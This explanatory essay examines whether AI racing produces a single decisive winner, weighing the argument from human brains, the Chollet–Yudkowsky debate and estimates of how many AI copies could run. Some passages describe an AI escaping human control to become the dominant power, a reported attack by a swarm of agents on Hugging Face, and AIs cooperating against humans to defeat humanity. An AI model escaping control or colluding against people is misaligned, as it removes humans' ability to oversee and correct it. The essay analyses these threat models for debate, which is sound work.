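# Will advanced AI lead to a single decisive endgame? The claim, and the reply that human-level intelligence already exists in human brains

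## What the claim of a single endgame says

The single-endgame claim is that competition over artificial intelligence (AI) leads to one final contest, whose winner gains lasting power over everyone else. Politicians, company executives and researchers have put forward versions of it, mostly about the rivalry between the United States and China. The versions differ a good deal in what the winner gets.

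President Donald Trump's version of the claim is the shortest. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls AI 'Bigger Than Oil' In the Race Against China*, he used nearly the same words in an interview with Punchbowl News, where he talked mostly about data centres, energy and the prospect that AI could outgrow oil. Nothing in the post or the interview implies that the loser would stay behind permanently.

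The *AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan's next sentence, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of staff comments from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. This describes market leadership with military gains. The administration compares the race to the space race, which the United States won without gaining any power to command the Soviet Union. The plan also promotes American AI technology abroad, which fits the aim of having other countries build on American standards better than the aim of being alone in holding a decisive capability. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME in *The Race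 for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply) was "overblown and unlikely to happen".

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress on the security side of trade with China, had gone further the year before. It delivered its annual report on 19 November 2024, according to the covering letter in the *2024 Executive Summary* (USCC, 2024). The report's top recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024), was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the secret wartime effort that built the first nuclear bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this framing, the contest has an end point, unlike competition for market leadership. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told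 Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

Mateusz, who wrote a critique of racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the rise of this stricter version to 2024. Before then, people who talked about an "AI race" mostly didn't specify whether they meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition. Two 2024 essays did the most to spread the stricter version. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* referred to "robust military superiority".

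### The terms

Both phrases are close in meaning to an older one, "decisive strategic advantage". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A state that could destroy all its rivals' nuclear forces at once, without facing retaliation, would probably have such an advantage. The United States has the strongest armed forces in the world, but it does not have a decisive strategic advantage today because Russia and China could strike back.

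Bostrom's other term, singleton, means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples would be a world government, an AI that ruled the planet, or a treaty organisation whose decisions no state could defy. A decisive strategic advantage is the capacity to impose a singleton, and either can exist without the other. A state might have the capacity and never use it, or states might negotiate a singleton that none of them could have imposed.

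AGI has many definitions. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a demanding one, by which AGI means AI agents that pursue complex goals on their own over long periods and are at least as proficient as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. A single such system could draft a contract, debug a program and design an experiment as well as a leading lawyer, programmer and biologist.

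Human-level AI is AI that matches humans at cognitive work, but the term is vague unless the speaker specifies which humans, which work and at what cost. It could mean a program that keeps accounts as well as an average bookkeeper and costs the same as the bookkeeper's wage, or one that matches the best mathematicians but costs a thousand times their salary.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Chess programs are already far better than the best human players, but only at chess. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans could be as great as the gap between humans and frogs or fieldmice.

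Finally, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If one laboratory trains a model in March and its rival has an equally good one in September, the lead in March was six months. A six-month lead may give a trivial advantage in power if the field is moving slowly, or an enormous one if it is moving fast.

### Five premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: that AGI is technically feasible soon; that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gets a decisive strategic advantage; that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets it; and that somebody else is already racing or will be. The second assumption contains the claim of a single endgame. The reasoning behind it is that AGI would automate most or all labour, that this automation would greatly speed up economic and technological progress,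 and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority.

That assumption combines several steps, and a critic may accept the first steps and reject the last. Separating these steps, and adding the permanence that "won for good" requires, gives five premises that can be tested separately against evidence. In the examples, A and B are rival states.

1. Some level of AI capability is decisive: a side that has it can dominate opponents who do not. This fails if every improvement adds some power and none of them tips the balance. Wealth works roughly like that. A country can be the first to reach every level of income, stay ahead for a century and get its way more often as a result, and there is still no income at which it has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no "GDP race" for this reason.

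2. The first to reach that level gains the advantage even over a rival just behind. Suppose A's system could disarm any country that relies on today's defences. B, two months behind, already has defences good enough to stop it. A may stay two months ahead for decades and get nothing from it.

3. The advantage lasts, or grows, long enough for its holder to use it. Suppose B has no defence at all, but A needs six months to prepare its attack, and in the second month B's spies steal A's model. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

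4. The holder can turn the advantage into control over others. Mateusz's examples are the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents for years on end and, in Mateusz's judgement, failed to get the political result it wanted.

5. That control endures. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire, and his generals fought over the pieces after his death in 323 BC. *The Spectator* magazine promises the owner of the winning AI model the position of "a new Alexander the Great" (The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence* (2025)), which is perhaps not the comparison it wanted.

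Iraq is a weaker example of failed control than Vietnam, because the United States did remove Saddam Hussein's government and failed only afterwards. Mateusz also brings up North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons, and concedes that industrialised countries have little to gain there. The island does illustrate a condition that people add to the claim without stating it, which is that the winner must gain control by means it finds morally acceptable. Outsiders could take North Sentinel by force, but they cannot convert its people to their way of life by such means. Bostrom's definition sets no such limit. Advocates of racing usually want American values to prevail by means Americans would accept, and that takes a larger advantage than conquest does.

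Nuclear weapons raise a more direct doubt about control. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. In response, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, B's deterrent would still work even if A were first, far ahead and secure in its lead.

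The claim needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each does not add up to much confidence in the whole. For illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the claim about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). The premises also affect one another. An intelligence explosion, if it happened, could turn a lead of weeks into a vast gap in capability, and would make it more likely both that the leader gains an advantage over a close rival and that the advantage lasts. This is why so much of the dispute is about the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

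Mateusz distinguishes between a theoretical and a practical thesis, and the distinction applies across the five premises. The theoretical thesis is that AI capable of giving a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, however hard it is to build or however long the work takes. The practical thesis is that the United States can build it in the present technological, social and geopolitical situation, and soon enough to justify the investment. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the second. Mateusz argues that the longer the project takes, the more room there is for accidents and unforeseen developments to determine who gets the technology first. Thought experiments about what a superintelligence could do support only the theoretical thesis. A budget request depends on the practical thesis, which in turn depends on facts about the actual leader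 and the actual followers.

Even the practical thesis is not enough to justify racing. Mateusz adds that racing must remain the best bet after rivals have reacted to it, either by starting their own project or, in the extreme case, by attacking pre-emptively. Neither thesis includes the premise that control lasts, so "complete world domination" could end after a decade.

### Who the winner would be

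Trump and the commission mean a state when they talk about the winner, while *The Spectator* means a company and expects whoever owns the winning model to "dominate the world". These views are harder to combine than the shared talk of winning suggests, because a company's staff and data centres are on some state's territory. In the same post in which he declared that the winner of AI wins, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that one of the company's more advanced models had been under a temporary ban. To win in the strict sense, a company would have to escape its own government's control before it dominated any other government, and a government would need firm control over the company that built the system.

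An AI system that escapes human control could also become the dominant power. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, and that an escaped superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch". In September 2026, Amodei warned of a smaller takeover. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and control of the internet is well short of world domination. But such a takeover could happen without anyone intending it, so which country is ahead matters little.

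The claim that there will be one winner is easy to confuse with the claim that everyone faces one outcome. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one party could win a race to AGI. That allows for no winner, whereas the single-endgame claim requires exactly one. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. On that view there is a decisive moment, but none of the states that raced wins. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, also described a decisive moment for everyone when he warned in November 2026 that choices over the next year would shape humanity's future. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which he added that "this path is not inevitable".

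A binding agreement would be a happier shared outcome. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. If such a treaty set up an authority that no state could defy on any matter, it would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense without anyone having won a race. A ban that the two governments enforced on themselves would fall far short of a singleton.

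There may also be no final outcome. If neither side can gain a decisive advantage, Mateusz expects something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, with both sides better armed and a high risk of a destructive exchange. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that losing a race is far less frightening in such a world, because the losers may catch up in time.

### The reply from human brains

Human-level intelligence already exists in about eight billion human brains. No person has used it to win a final victory over everyone else, and neither has any company or state that commands the work of millions of people. So human-level intelligence in a machine cannot be decisive merely because it is human-level. Anyone who expects an endgame has to name the further property that would make it decisive.

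Several people have made this reply, including the AI researcher François Chollet in a 2017 essay, but it has no standard text. It is mainly an objection to the premise that some level of capability is decisive, in the common version that puts that level at human ability. It is also an objection to the step from advantage to control, since the cleverest people do not usually govern the rest. Some who expect superintelligence soon accept part of this. Wang wrote that the remaining gaps between AI and superhuman performance in every field "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He still concluded that AI would probably outperform the best humans by a wide margin.

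The reply does not address the other three premises. All human groups have human brains, so their history is poor evidence of how much a few months' lead in something decisive would matter, or how long a winner could keep power. The strength of the reply also depends on what the other side means by AGI. *The Spectator* uses the term to mean only human-level intelligence, so the reply applies fully to its version of the claim. The reply applies less to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, because no human brain has ever matched the best humans in every field at once.

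## The argument that human-level intelligence already exists in human brains

The reply from human brains comes down to four steps.

1. About eight billion human brains have human-level intelligence.
2. None of their owners has gained lasting dominance over everyone else by that intelligence alone.
3. So human-level intelligence is not sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage.
4. So anyone who expects the first human-level AI to bring such an advantage must name some further property that the AI would have and a brain lacks.

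The logic of this reply is hard to fault. A single counterexample would refute the idea that human-level intelligence is enough to dominate everyone else, and if the idea were true, billions of people would each be able to dominate all the others, which is impossible.

The argument refutes a view that few people who expect an endgame hold, that human-level intelligence is decisive no matter who else has it. Most of them think it would be decisive for one party whose rivals have nothing like it. In a town where everyone can read, reading gives nobody power over the rest, but that doesn't show what the only reader in a town of illiterates could do. Similarly, the existence of eight billion human brains is evidence about what happens when intelligence is widely shared. Whether it is also evidence about AI depends on whether AI will give one party abilities that its rivals lack.

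### Chollet's stronger version

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was writing about an intelligence explosion rather than races between states, but his reasons, if they are good, apply to machine intelligence well above the human level, which makes his version stronger than the four steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length and answers it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

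Chollet first claims that intelligence depends on its situation. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days, because so much of the brain is built for hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. He also says that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to write.

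He concludes from this that civilisation is the real problem solver, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". The rest of the system is books, computers, mathematics, institutions and other people. On this view, the environment limits what people achieve today, and better brains would change little.

His third claim is closest to the four steps. If the brain were the defining factor, he argues, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems everyone had thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Venkatesh Rao makes the same observation about holders of IQ records, whose life stories are often sad or unimpressive, and infers that intelligence has diminishing returns even in the environment humans have built for themselves. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a 2017 blog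 response to Chollet, agrees that influential people typically didn't gain their influence through intelligence alone. His example is William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

Finally, no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet accepts that civilisation may produce AI smarter than any one person, after billions of people have worked towards it over thousands of years. He expects that a superhuman AI, like a person, would contribute to the next generation of AI but could not build it alone.

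If this is right, a state that owned the best AI model would own one excellent part of a system whose other parts (factories, laboratories, trained people, trade) it had not improved. Its power would therefore grow much less than the quality of the model. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, extends the first step of the argument from human-level to superhuman intelligence. He writes that greater-than-human intelligences are already "all around us" and advance science in ways that no individual could. A large company or a research community can do things that no single mind can, but none has gained permanent dominance.

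### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky addresses only whether Chollet's arguments are valid, and says outright that he isn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. So if his reply succeeds, it removes an objection to the endgame claim but doesn't add support for it.

He starts with generality. Chollet had written that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin tosses, Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

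(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 1/2 before any toss. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about 2/3. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect only for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also does well on coins with any other bias. A human is more general still. A person shown a head followed by two tails, over and over, sees the pattern and predicts every toss, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads each time.

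None of these predictors beats chance on a sequence of pure noise, and the theorem gives noise the same weight as every other kind of problem. But the actual world is full of patterns, so one mind can be more general than another even though no mind is completely general. Yudkowsky points out that humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. He is right that humans are more general, and Chollet's theorem is irrelevant to the dispute. However, we can't infer from the ranking of predictors how far humans are from the best possible mind, or how much power a mind would gain as it approached that limit.

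Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to much of what Chollet says about bodies and upbringing. Any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation, but that doesn't mean it needs a great deal of experience or thirty years to acquire it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that needs three days to learn to control an octopus body, and asks why the three days should matter.

On very high IQ, he replies that the human range is narrow. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other brains and did not run ten thousand times faster. It probably didn't contain any major machinery that other brains lack either, for genetic reasons. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024) would have all ten, so natural selection would have almost no chance to favor the ability. Complex abilities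 therefore tend to be either universal in a species or absent from it, which means that geniuses have the same equipment as everyone else, with small variations.

John von Neumann was a brilliant mathematician who did not rule anyone. That would be about equally likely whether a mind a hundred times larger than his could do extraordinary things or very little, so it is hardly evidence for either. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee who judged what is possible by the smartest chimpanzees, which do not build rockets, could conclude that nobody will ever walk on the Moon.

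I think the inference from human geniuses to a ceiling on machine intelligence fails, but the record of geniuses still gives a rough idea of how much power extra intelligence brings within the human range, which seems to be not much. That is relevant to an AI just above the human level, but much less relevant to one far above it. Chollet later made a different argument for a ceiling, in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He wrote that intelligence is a ratio with an upper bound, and that improving it is like making a ball rounder, so at some point further gains are marginal. Towell accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but rejects most of the rest. Even if there is such a bound, the ball analogy doesn't show that humans are already close to it.

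Yudkowsky's example of a machine that passed the human maximum is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a large store of recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many centuries, and beginners learn it from masters. No person, however talented, could reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat the professionals. So in at least one field, a single system surpassed what a civilisation had learned without starting from any of it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had already refuted the general principle that no single agent can get much further than civilisation on a problem when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

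Go is an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, each practice game costs very little, and the winner is always clear. A laboratory that wants to know whether a drug is safe has to give it to someone and wait. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection and asks why anyone should suppose a sharp distinction between Go and the wider problems that humans solve, given that human civilisation also taught itself. But the objection holds even without a sharp distinction, because feedback from the physical world is slower and more expensive than feedback from a game. Yudkowsky allows for something like this in his own guess about AI research. He thinks that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fifty times, which is still an enormous acceleration but only a twentieth of what the speed of thought alone would suggest.

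Even a hostile commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* considered Chollet's passage on bottlenecks the only valid argument in the essay. Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves, the parts that have not improved begin to limit the whole. MIRI argues that smart agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find them, or else the world economy would have stopped growing when wheat ran short in the Middle Ages. Both points are true, but neither Chollet nor MIRI measures how much bottlenecks would slow a self-improving AI.

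### Kasparov versus the World

The claim that civilisation is the real problem solver implies that many minds together can outdo one exceptional mind. Yudkowsky thinks humans combine badly, and he cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played against internet users who voted on their moves.

Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, reports that more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries submitted votes (its list of figures gives more than 58,000). Kasparov played White and made his first move on 21 June. After each of his moves, the World Team had a day to respond. Four teenage experts published recommendations, everyone could discuss them on a public bulletin board, and the move with the most votes became the World's move. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The game ended after four months and 62 moves, when 51 percent of the voters chose to resign.

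Yudkowsky describes a case in which one brain beat a group with thousands of times as much brain matter. He attributes the group's loss to the low bandwidth of human speech, and concludes that an opponent can defeat a thousand brains working in parallel with less than a thousand times the processing power of one brain.

The details of the game make that conclusion much less secure. Kasparov had help from Yuri Dokhoian, Boris Alterman and various computers, and The Independent reported during the game that together they had put more than a hundred hours of work into it. The World also did not use thousands of brains in any useful sense. Most voters were following advice, and on one move, according to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the world*, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. The serious analysis came from a much smaller group that formed around the bulletin board and Irina Krush,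 the fifteen-year-old US women's champion and one of the four official experts.

Kasparov could also read much of the World's discussion, which was public, while the World could not see what he and his helpers were discussing. Nielsen writes that he used the World's discussion extensively. Early in the game, for example, Krush posted a prediction that he would retreat a knight to a certain square. Krush and Regan (1999) recount in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that Kasparov chose another square and joked that it was not the one Ms Krush expected. She had been hoping for that move, because she had spent over a week preparing a new reply to it, which he later called "a great move". Towards the end, Kenneth Regan, an International Master on the World's side, explained the team's endgame strategy on a public web page, *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*.

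Despite these advantages, Kasparov found the game extremely hard. He said that the result could have gone either way in the middle of the game, and that he had spent more energy on it than on any other in his career. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier internet team, and Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Krush kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each. People could see which lines others had already refuted, so they did not repeat the work. Stronger players, among them the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began to send her their ideas. The World played her recommendation every time from move 10 to move 50, even when the other three experts disagreed. Nielsen thinks the team became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov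 at his peak.

It is hard to say how much of that strength came from pooling. A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. By the standard rating formula, a player with that lead scores 85 to 91 percent on average, so holding him level for fifty moves was much better than Krush could have expected to do alone. But the commenter pointed out that allowing a day per move itself narrows gaps in skill, since everyone has time to consult books and move the pieces around. In correspondence chess, the commenter had trouble beating people rated a thousand points below him. He also thought that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together at that pace would be favourites against Kasparov. If he is right, a few people who work well together do better than either a lone champion or a crowd.

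The organisation around the vote was fragile. In *Chess Dispute*, an account published shortly before the game ended, Bean describes a participant who voted about 250 times for a move that gave away the queen, to prove that cheating was possible. The move finished in the top five. At move 58 an e-mail problem kept Krush's recommendation off the voting page, and the World chose a losing move that the bulletin board had already refuted. Bean blames Microsoft for the loss. Complete computer analysis of the endgame, possible only years later, points to an earlier mistake. The World could still have drawn at move 54, but it followed Krush's recommendation, which lost. Another of the experts, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have saved the game.

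The game supports Yudkowsky's point that adding minds is not the same as adding intelligence, since most of the 50,000 participants added nothing to the quality of play. It also supports Chollet and Naam, because a good arrangement of people and tools was worth more than several of its strongest members. It can't establish that one mind beats many, because both sides had helpers and computers, one side held its discussion in the open, and this was a single game that was drawn until eight moves before the end. Chess also suits a lone thinker unusually well, because one person can keep the whole position in mind. Nobody can do that with a semiconductor factory or an air force, where thousands of people each know something the others do not.

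### A newcomer among equals

The original argument does not address the case where only one side has a given level of intelligence. No person dominates the rest partly because the rest are equals. A would-be ruler who is as clever as everyone else faces billions of people who can see what he is doing, organise against him and copy whatever works. When some groups of people have conquered others, both sides had human brains, so the difference lay in something else. The second step of the argument is true, but it covers only what happens when everyone has the same ability.

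Humans are the one case of sole possession, and Yudkowsky often returns to it. They were the only species with human-level intelligence, and they came to dominate the others so thoroughly that the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions. A sufficiently large gap in cognitive ability can therefore be decisive. People who doubt that any level of intelligence could bring domination have to explain why this case doesn't count against them.

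Chollet gives a partial answer when he says that a human who grew up alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Barak puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years, and for most of that time people lived in small foraging bands with no cities, writing or metal. They had modern brains, but they first had to accumulate tools and knowledge over thousands of generations. Chimpanzees had just as much time, though, and accumulated very little. The human brain made it possible to accumulate culture, which made the species powerful. Because the two came together, comparing species can't separate their effects.

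Barak mentions the Neanderthals in passing, and their case complicates both sides' arguments. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, yet they disappeared some 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Researchers still disagree about why. If a small difference in ability was the cause, near-equality protects less than the argument from brains assumes. But the case has little to do with intelligence if they disappeared because of modern humans' greater numbers, disease or climate. Whatever the cause, the replacement was unplanned and took thousands of years.

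A more serious difficulty with the chimpanzee comparison is that the first humans met no opponents with their own kind of intelligence, whereas the first human-level AI will arrive in a world that already contains eight billion human-level minds. Those minds have also built armies, companies, laboratories and intelligence services. An AI that matched a capable adult in every respect but exceeded one in none would give its owner the equivalent of one more capable employee.

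An AI could therefore be decisive only by being more capable than the people and institutions that might oppose it. Human-level intelligence gives a newcomer no decisive advantage because its opponents have it too. This reasoning supports the third step better than the historical record does, because it would hold even if no one had ever tried to conquer anything.

The surplus need not be large compared with all eight billion people, since most of them do not design chips, plan missile defences or do AI research. If a few thousand people do the work that decides a contest, the AI should be compared with those people and their equipment. An AI that did not noticeably increase the world's total intelligence could still outclass everyone in one critical field. Proponents of the endgame claim would then have to show that superiority in that field would give it power over everyone else.

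The strength of the comparison also depends on who the winner is. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, recruit humans to their side or steal the design. Humans might one day be in a similar position relative to an AI that has escaped their control, if its advantage were large enough and no other AI of comparable ability were working for them. But when two states compete, there are humans on both sides, and each can train models, hire the other's researchers and steal the other's files. The state with the second-best AI would resemble the chimpanzees only if its AI were hopelessly inferior and stayed that way. So the example makes it plausible that some intelligence could dominate humanity, but it gives very little support to the idea that one country will use AI to dominate another.

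The first step holds for ordinary human ability but not for AGI in the demanding sense, because such a system would already have a surplus over any individual, though perhaps not over a university. The second step is true but proves less than it seems to. The third holds because the opposition is also human-level. The fourth also holds, and it is the useful part of the argument because it means that anyone who predicts an endgame must say what the surplus consists of.

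This burden can be met, at least in theory. Barak, who agrees with Chollet about individual geniuses, thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. He therefore disagrees with Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, although he thinks better tools are more likely than simulated people to accelerate it. The further property could thus be quantity, speed or cost, as well as intelligence beyond the human range.

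Reasoning of this kind can show that human-level AI would not necessarily be decisive, and that the limits of human genius are not necessarily the limits of machines. Human domination of other species also shows that a decisive gap is possible in principle, which is the theoretical thesis that Mateusz distinguishes from the practical one. But comparisons with chimpanzees, octopuses or von Neumann cannot establish how large a gap would be needed against modern states, or how many months one state could keep it.

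## What copying, speed and low cost would add to a human-level mind

The main reply to the argument from human brains is that an AI with only human-level ability could still have advantages no person has. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, and nobody can duplicate her. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as it has chips for, possibly at several times human speed, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. If the copies also cost less than human workers and work together more smoothly, their owner could have an enormous advantage over its opponents even though no copy is smarter than a person. This reply doesn't depend on how far a mind can rise above the human level, which Chollet and Yudkowsky dispute.

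### From a training run to a population

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that humanity could lose even to AIs of roughly human ability. Others had described a superintelligence that hacks, persuades and invents weapons far better than any human. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company builds a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and he asks how many copies the company could run.

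The calculation needs two quantities: the computing work it takes to train the system, and the computing power it takes to run one copy. The unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Karnofsky takes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running. He bases both on the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirements by comparison with the human brain. A company that could afford the training could spend the same amount of computing on copies:

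10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

So the company could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so each could run for over four times the 2,000 hours in a human working year. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

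Estimates of both inputs vary widely. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy is ten times Karnofsky's, and substituting her estimate alone would reduce the population to 30 million. His figure for training compute is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036.

By 2026, training runs were still far below 10³⁰ FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, puts its training at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandth of that, which is a guess based on the company's total computing supply. This isn't behind Karnofsky's schedule, since training runs would only have to double in size every year to reach his figure by 2036. But if human-level AI arrived early, with a training run of only 10²⁷ FLOP, the same division would give about 300,000 copies for a year rather than 300 million.

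Running a human-level mind may take less computation than Karnofsky assumed, which would raise the number again. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, a word or piece of a word. It also estimated that a person's thinking in an eight-hour day is equivalent to 240,000 tokens. At that pace, GPT-5 would need only about 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's figure. However, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour. If the number of tokens and the FLOP per token are both at the upper end of their ranges, GPT-5 needs at least as much computation as Karnofsky assumed.

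Epoch AI's own estimate starts from the output of the chips that OpenAI had for running models, which it puts at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by 240,000 tokens per human working day gives the equivalent of 80 million workers, and dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of programming tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which divides the computing power of the chips by an estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000. These workers can do only the tasks that AI could do in 2025, which excludes much of what a human employee does.

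Other estimates fall within the same wide range. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Aschenbrenner's forecast of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten times human speed. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimated that all the Nvidia computing power in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers.

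In all these estimates, the number of copies depends on the number of chips. That weakens the case that whoever builds human-level AI first wins. Suppose country A trains a human-level model in March and country B trains an equally good one in May, but B has twice as many chips. From May, B can have the larger AI workforce, so A's two-month lead is decisive only if A can do something irreversible in that time.

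Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and keep one another in check. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs cooperate against humans. This is a good answer to his question of whether AIs could defeat humanity, but it doesn't apply to a contest between two governments that each control their own AIs. In that case, the balance of power could work much as it does now.

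### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of anything that exists today. The companies and research communities that Naam calls greater-than-human intelligences don't meet this definition. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

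Copying human-level AI could produce the speed and collective forms of superintelligence without the quality form. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a large enough population of human-level minds might produce a qualitatively smarter one. If so, AI would stay at the human level only for a time, and how long would depend on how hard the smarter mind was to build.

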